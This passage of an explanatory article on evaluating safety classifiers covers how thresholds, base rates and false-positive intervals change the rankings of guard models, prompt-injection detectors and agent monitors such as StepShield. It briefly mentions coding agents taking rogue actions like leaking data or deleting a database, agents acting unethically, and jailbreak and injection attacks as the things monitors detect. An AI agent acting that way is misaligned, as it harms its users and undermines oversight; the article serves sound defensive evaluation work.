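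Tasawong and colleagues then varied the threshold for three models. F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, and fell as the threshold rose. For Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model that they instructed to act as a guard, F1 hardly changed. They conclude that using the customary threshold of 0.5 can greatly understate how well a guard performs. That threshold can also distort rankings, because it lowers F1 much more for some models than for others.

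The peak near 0.1 suggests that the guards' scores are too low for these texts. If scores are calibrated, the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1, so 0.1 would be right only for a guard whose best F1 was 0.2. But ShieldGemma 9B already had an F1 of 0.69 on both the general and the cultural prompts in English. A developer who used 0.1 on a chat log would also be using a threshold suited to data where harm is common.

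### Rewording a judge's instructions

Rewording a judge's instructions can have much the same effect as moving a threshold. The table completes the results of Fomin's test with a Llama judge, which used about 10,000 prompts and four sets of instructions:

| Judge's instructions | Injections caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
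| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assigns the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| For comparison: the probe at 0.5 | 68.2% | 3.4% |

On detection rate alone, the judge ranks below the probe under three sets of instructions and above it under the fourth. Compared with the basic request, the security-analyst instructions raise the judge's detection rate more than eightfold and its false alarm rate more than thirteenfold, as a much looser threshold might.

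When the instructions mentioned indirect injection, the judge caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than with the basic request. Moving a threshold cannot improve both, so the new wording must have made the model better at telling attacks from harmless prompts.

Fomin's main comparison used the basic request. At a matched false-positive rate of 4.4%, the probe caught 64.9% of indirect injections and the judge caught 7.1%, a gap of 58 percentage points. On the smaller sample, the judge with worked examples came within 22 points of the probe at nearly the same false-positive rate. The probe still ranked first, but most of its apparent advantage came from the judge's poor instructions. The probe can't be compared with the security-analyst version of the judge because there is no figure for the probe at a false-positive rate of 18.9%.

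New instructions can change which classifier ranks first even on AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Tasawong and colleagues told three models to consider the norms of the relevant country when judging English prompts on culturally sensitive topics. A Gemma model adapted for Southeast Asia overtook the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, as Gemma's AUPRC rose from 0.654 to 0.689 and Llama's fell from 0.679 to 0.673.

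### Where the threshold made no difference

If one classifier catches more harmful content than another at every false-positive rate, it ranks higher whenever both are held to the same false-positive limit. Comparisons rarely test every rate, but several show the same order at all the rates they test.

Fomin's comparison with Llama Guard 3 is one of these. The table shows the share of attacks caught when both classifiers flag 3.0% of harmless prompts, alongside the probe's results at 0.5:

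| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, matched | Probe at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 69.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 71.2% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 27.4% | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Password extraction | 15.2% | 54.1% | 79.2% |

Llama Guard led on harmful requests at both settings, and the probe led on the other three types. Their false-positive rates at the default settings, 3.0% and 6.8%, were much closer than those in the comparison with PromptGuard 2, and the differences in detection were large. When choosing between these two, which attacks to expect matters more than the exact threshold.

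Rankings based on small differences in detection are less reliable. The judge with the basic request caught 60.0% of jailbreaks. The probe caught 71.2% at a threshold of 0.5, 59.5% at 0.9, and 62.7% when its false-positive rate matched the judge's. The judge caught more than the probe only when the probe's threshold was 0.9, but the results at 0.9 and at the matched rate are both close enough to the judge's to treat as ties.

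On Vicuna, Tehabsim and colleagues' five detectors ranked in the same order under both budgets, with MTK first and perplexity last. On Llama-2, the linear probe and GradSafe held the first two places under both. The crossing curves on Llama-3 and Mistral are therefore not typical of every model in the study.

ShieldGemma's low scores don't explain all of its losses either. On Tasawong and colleagues' general English prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B beats ShieldGemma 9B on AUPRC, 0.939 to 0.860, and on F1, 0.841 to 0.686. The published figures imply that Llama Guard caught about 79% of harmful prompts and ShieldGemma about 57%, and that Llama Guard had slightly fewer false alarms. Lowering ShieldGemma's threshold would catch more harmful prompts but also add false alarms.

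Changing the threshold can also have little effect when nearly all of a classifier's scores lie close to 0 or 1, because thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 then produce almost the same verdicts. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found this problem in filters that check documents for planted falsehoods before a language model uses them. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, they report that a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is changed no decision in 12 of 26 test settings.

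A ranking that stays the same because F1 is insensitive to the threshold is of limited use to a developer who needs fewer false alarms. Gemma-3 27B, whose F1 barely changed with the threshold, flagged 44% of the harmless English prompts in the general set. Raising its threshold within the usual range would probably do little to reduce that.

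## How to report results for more than one base rate

Readers can use a guard's true-positive and false-positive rates at a stated threshold to work out its precision, F1 and number of false alarms for any base rate, which they can't do from F1 alone.

Few evaluations include this calculation. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in the test sets that contained both classes, and none of the eleven studies varied that share.

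### StepShield's precision at other base rates

One study that did restate its results is *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), which tested monitors that watch coding agents for rogue actions, such as leaking data or deleting a database. The best monitor, a GPT-4.1-mini model that judged each step, caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of clean ones. For a base rate of 8.1%, its precision is

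0.954 × 0.081 / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) = 0.60

The same calculation for other base rates gives:

| Base rate | Precision | Rogue runs caught per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 4,770 | 280 |
| 8.1% | 60% | 773 | 515 |
| 1% | 15% | 95 | 554 |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 10 | 559 |

When harm is rare, the number of false alarms per 10,000 inputs hardly depends on the base rate. A team that doesn't know its base rate can still predict how many false alarms its reviewers will face. But the count doesn't include harmful inputs that the monitor misses, so a monitor that never flags anything gets a perfect score of zero.

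A reported rate also needs a unit, such as per step or per run. StepShield's runs average about 13 steps. If a monitor wrongly flagged 5.6% of individual steps, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in more than half of all clean runs.

### Why the false-positive rate needs an interval

StepShield's 5.6% corresponds to six false alarms in 108 clean runs. The 95% interval for such a result runs from 2.6% to 11.6%. The recall of 95.4% corresponds to 103 of 108 rogue runs, with an interval from 90% to 98%. The two intervals have very different effects on precision:

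| What varies | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, from 11.6% down to 2.6% | 42% to 77% | 0.8% to 3.6% |
| Recall, from 90% up to 98% | 59% to 61% | 1.6% to 1.7% |

At low base rates, halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles precision. Brabec and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a recall of 60%, known to within 6 percentage points, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, known to within 0.05 points. At a base rate of about 0.15%, its precision could be anywhere from 34% to 66%.

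Some researchers discard examples until the test set has the base rate they want. Brabec and colleagues advise against this because it throws away information about the error rates. When they drew 30 random subsamples of an image dataset, the precision-recall curves varied considerably. Abbasi and colleagues subsampled in an earlier version of their study, and for one detector at a base rate of 2%, the interval around average precision was 2.46 times wider than when they kept all the data and reweighted it.

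A false-positive rate of zero needs an interval too. Abbasi and colleagues found that one of their detectors flagged none of 825 harmless runs. They reported its precision as 1.000 at a base rate of 2%, but added that its true precision could be as low as 0.771.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict from an agent's early steps that it will end up acting unethically. It reports a precision of 1.000 for GPT-5.4 at a base rate of 8% but gives no such lower limit. If this means that GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on the benchmark's 500 or so ethical runs, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.6%. With its recall of 69%, precision would then be 91% at a base rate of 8% and only 10% at 0.1%.

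### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

If every classifier in a comparison has the same false-positive rate, readers only need to compare detection rates. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, evaluate their company's prompt-attack detector this way. They choose one threshold for 16 public benchmarks that keeps the pooled false-positive rate at or below 1%. When a competitor has published a different false-positive rate, they adjust their threshold to match it. They acknowledge that choosing the matched threshold on the same data they score makes their results look slightly too good.

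The method assumes that the harmless examples resemble the traffic the classifier will screen. Goehausen and Sousa's published baseline implies that about 73% of their 12,111 samples are attacks, which leaves about 3,300 harmless ones, all from public benchmarks. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate on those prompts could have a rate of several per cent on a chat log, as happened with many of the thresholds that other teams applied to new data. Karne and Cunningham's team set thresholds on WildChat conversations, which gives a better indication of how a classifier would treat ordinary users.

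### Precision and F1 at a reference base rate

Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, restate precision by changing how much each false alarm counts. With π for the test set's base rate and π₀ for the reference base rate,

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + k × FP), where k = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

"Calibrated" here describes the measure and is unrelated to calibrated scores. At its loose threshold, the example classifier produces 900 true positives and 100 false positives on the balanced benchmark of 2,000 messages. For a reference base rate of 1%, k is 99, which scales the 100 false positives to 9,900, so precision is 900 / (900 + 9,900), or 8.3%. Recall stays at 90%, so the calibrated F1 is 0.15. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of methods for controlling language models, uses an equivalent formula for F1.

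The reference base rate should depend on the purpose. Siblini and colleagues suggest a historical average for monitoring a classifier over time, an agreed figure for a contract, and the developer's lowest expected base rate for planning a deployment. They warn that the choice can change which classifier looks best, just as it changes which of the example classifier's thresholds has the higher F1.

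A single reference base rate makes scores comparable, but it can hide such a crossover. Brabec and colleagues therefore recommend plotting F1 or precision against the base rate, on a logarithmic axis so that 1% and 0.1% are easy to tell apart. If there is no room for a plot, a table with three or four base rates gives most of the same information.

### Expected cost and break-even ratios

Expected cost adds up both kinds of error, weighted by how bad they are. With the symbols used earlier, the average cost per input is

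expected cost = p × (1 − T) × M + (1 − p) × F × A

where M is the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. This is the measure closest to what a developer actually has to decide, but people rarely agree on M and A, and a study can make almost any threshold look best by choosing them.

A break-even ratio avoids having to choose. Moving from the strict to the loose example threshold catches another 30% of harmful messages and flags another 9% of harmless ones. The move therefore pays off if

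M / A > 0.09 × (1 − p) / (0.30 × p)

At a base rate of 1%, a miss has to be about 30 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 0.1% about 300 times. Readers can then judge whether their misses are that serious.

### When is a base rate realistic?

A study can call a base rate realistic if the rate comes from a random sample of the traffic in question, labelled under the same policy and counted in the same unit. StepShield's 8.1% doesn't meet this standard, because it is the share of rogue runs (639 of 7,935) in a test set that Felicia and colleagues constructed. They defend it as conservative because agents fail more often in other studies, but several of the figures they cite come from tests designed to provoke failures. They also write that genuine rogue events are "too rare for statistical evaluation", which suggests a much lower rate.

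The error rates and the base rate come from different sets of runs. Felicia and colleagues measured false alarms on 108 clean runs, each matched to a rogue run with the same task. In the set used for the base rate, 91% of the harmless runs have no such match. If these unmatched runs are easier to recognise as harmless, the 60% precision is an underestimate for that set, but only a test on them could show this.

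*PreAct-Bench* takes its base rate of 8% from studies of toxic messages in chat logs and applies it to unethical behaviour by agents. It acknowledges in a footnote that the two rates differ and calls the figure the closest available proxy, so 8% should not be read as an estimate of how often agents misbehave. The calculation is still a useful warning about how low precision can be when unethical behaviour is rare. Gemma3-27B had one of the highest F1 scores on the balanced benchmark, at 0.839, but its precision at a base rate of 8% is only 0.349.

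If no one has measured the base rate, it is better to follow Abbasi and colleagues, who report results at base rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. They explain that the size of their test set determined the lowest rate.

### What reweighting cannot correct

Restating precision for a new base rate leaves the error rates as they were, so it can't account for score shift.

Abbasi and colleagues measured how much precision can change with the choice of harmless examples, even at a fixed base rate. One of their detectors flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a base rate of 2%, its precision was 0.117 with only ordinary harmless runs, three times the 0.039 it had with only hard negatives. With the test set's own mix, its precision was 0.076.

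Recall depends just as much on the harmful examples, as Karne's comparison of blunt and indirect requests showed. A report should therefore describe where both the harmful and benign examples came from, and give separate error rates for sources that differ a lot.

### Is recall the critical measure?

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* ranks its 14 guards by recall. The top guard, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, catches 84.0% of unsafe prompts. The published confusion matrix implies that the guard also flags about 46% of safe prompts.

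The first place depends on how the benchmark treats Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial":

| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | False-positive rate | Rank by recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 84.0% | about 46% | 1st |
| Safe | 46.8% | about 7% | 10th |

A program that flags everything would beat all 14 guards on recall. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) objects to tests that contain only harmful items because they reward a model for flagging everything and hide its false alarms. The objection applies equally to a mixed test that ranks models by recall. Hu's benchmark draws about 200 items from each of seven datasets, half of them harmful, and reports misses and false alarms separately. Llama-3.1-8B missed 7.7% of harmful items, the second-lowest miss rate among the five models in the main ranking, but flagged 85% of benign ones. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items and flagged 10%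 of benign ones.

Chu and colleagues report the false-positive rate because, when they deployed guards, false alarms made the product noticeably worse for users and raised maintenance costs.

The recall-first argument is right that a miss is often worse than a false alarm, which justifies giving misses more weight but not ignoring false alarms. If Qwen3Guard's error rates stayed the same on traffic where 1% of prompts are harmful, counting "controversial" as unsafe would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.1%, a miss would have to be about 1,000 times as bad. Missing some harms may be that bad, but missing profanity, which the benchmark also counts as unsafe, surely isn't.

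The 46% probably overstates how often Qwen3Guard raises false alarms on ordinary chat. All the benchmark's safe prompts come from one dataset, where a prompt counts as safe if its automatic toxicity score is below 0.5. The benchmark's precision figures for other cut-offs imply that nearly nine in ten of the guard's false alarms were on prompts scoring between 0.3 and 0.5. Many of these are borderline cases that another annotator might call unsafe.

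### Rules for leaderboards and registries

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail software includes a registry of published and newly measured guard scores. According to its page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the registry compares two scores only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test harness (the software that runs the test). It would not put an optimal F1 in the same column as an F1 at a threshold of 0.5. That kind of mismatch helped ShieldGemma in its published comparison with WildGuard. The label-mapping rule would also separate the two versions of Qwen3Guard in the table above. The registry gives a source for every number and shows missing scores as dashes, never as zeros.

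These rules prevent unfair comparisons, but even comparable F1 scores from a balanced dataset are a poor guide to performance on traffic with a base rate of 0.1%. The registry also records whether a guard was trained on the test data, but in the page's example this isn't a condition for comparing scores.

The company HiveTrace uses different rules for its leaderboard, described in its *Methodology*. It reports only a miss rate for datasets with no safe items and only a false-positive rate for datasets with no harmful ones. For mixed datasets, it reports the harmonic mean of the share of harmful items caught and the share of safe items passed. The base rate doesn't affect this score, and a program that flags everything gets zero.

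Like balanced accuracy, this score favours the loose example threshold even when harm is rare. HiveTrace also states that it publishes no intervals or sample sizes, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

### The precedent in medical imaging

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for longer, because a disease can be common in one hospital and rare in another. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers for 30 medical imaging tasks on fixed data, then varied the class proportions in the test data. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, F1 differed from its value on balanced test data by up to 0.46.

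They propose five steps:

1. Estimate how common each class will be where the classifier is going to be used.
2. Recalibrate the scores for those proportions.
3. Choose expected cost as the measure, and calculate it with the same proportions.
4. Derive the decision rule from the costs and the recalibrated scores.
5. Validate the result on data from the new site.

With the simplest costs, recalibration reduced expected cost by 25% on average. The method doesn't need labelled images from the new site until the last step. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), the later journal version, adds that the class proportions can be estimated reliably from data.

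Moderation teams can reuse Godau and colleagues' procedure more safely than their numerical results. They shifted the base rates by resampling, so the images within each class stayed the same. Their most extreme two-class case has a base rate of about 9%, which is higher than in most chat logs.

Evidence from real hospitals is mixed. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tested a heart-disease model on patients from another source. Correcting only for the base rate, without local labels, cut the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.251 to 0.014. Recalibrating with local labels did better than this correction where the base rates differed most.

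In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report a shift that base rates alone could not explain. They set thresholds for Google's mammography system on older scans and then ran it silently at two London screening services. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers, so the team had to reset the thresholds after about two weeks. The shift was visible in the share of women flagged long before anyone could know which cancers the system had missed. It was not visible in AUROC, which was 0.98 on both the old and the new scans.

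### A sample report

Suppose the team with the example classifier labels 10,000 random messages from its log and finds ten harmful ones. That is enough to estimate the base rate roughly and the false-positive rate well, but too few to measure recall. The team therefore takes recall from the 1,000 harmful messages in its benchmark. Its report could look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Item | Entry |
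|---|---|
| Unit and policy | one user message; one category of serious harm |
| Thresholds | strict (high scores) and loose (high and middle scores), both fixed before the test |
| Harmless examples | 9,990 messages from a random sample of the log |
| Harmful examples | 1,000 messages from the benchmark |
| Base rate in the log | 0.1% (0.05% to 0.18%) |
| True-positive rate | strict 60% (57% to 63%); loose 90% (88% to 92%) |
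| False-positive rate | strict 1.0% (0.8% to 1.2%); loose 10.0% (9.4% to 10.6%) |
| Main weakness | harmful messages in the log may be harder to detect than those in the benchmark |

The second table shows the same results per 10,000 messages. The first three base rates cover the likely range, and 1% represents a wave of attacks. In each pair, the result for the strict threshold comes first.

| Result | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
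|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 3 / 4.5 | 6 / 9 | 12 / 18 | 60 / 90 |
| Harmful messages missed | 2 / 0.5 | 4 / 1 | 8 / 2 | 40 / 10 |
| False alarms | 100 / 1,000 | 100 / 999 | 100 / 998 | 99 / 990 |
| Precision | 2.9% / 0.4% | 5.7% / 0.9% | 11% / 1.8% | 38% / 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.18 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.15 |
| Strict beats flagging nothing if a miss is worse than | 33 false alarms | 17 | 8 | 1.7 |
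| Loose beats strict if a miss is worse than | 600 false alarms | 300 | 150 | 30 |

The ten harmful messages from the log still provide a rough check on the main weakness. If the strict threshold catches 60% of harmful messages in the log, there is only about a 1% chance that it would catch two or fewer of these ten. A result that low would strongly suggest that the benchmark's recall doesn't apply to the log.
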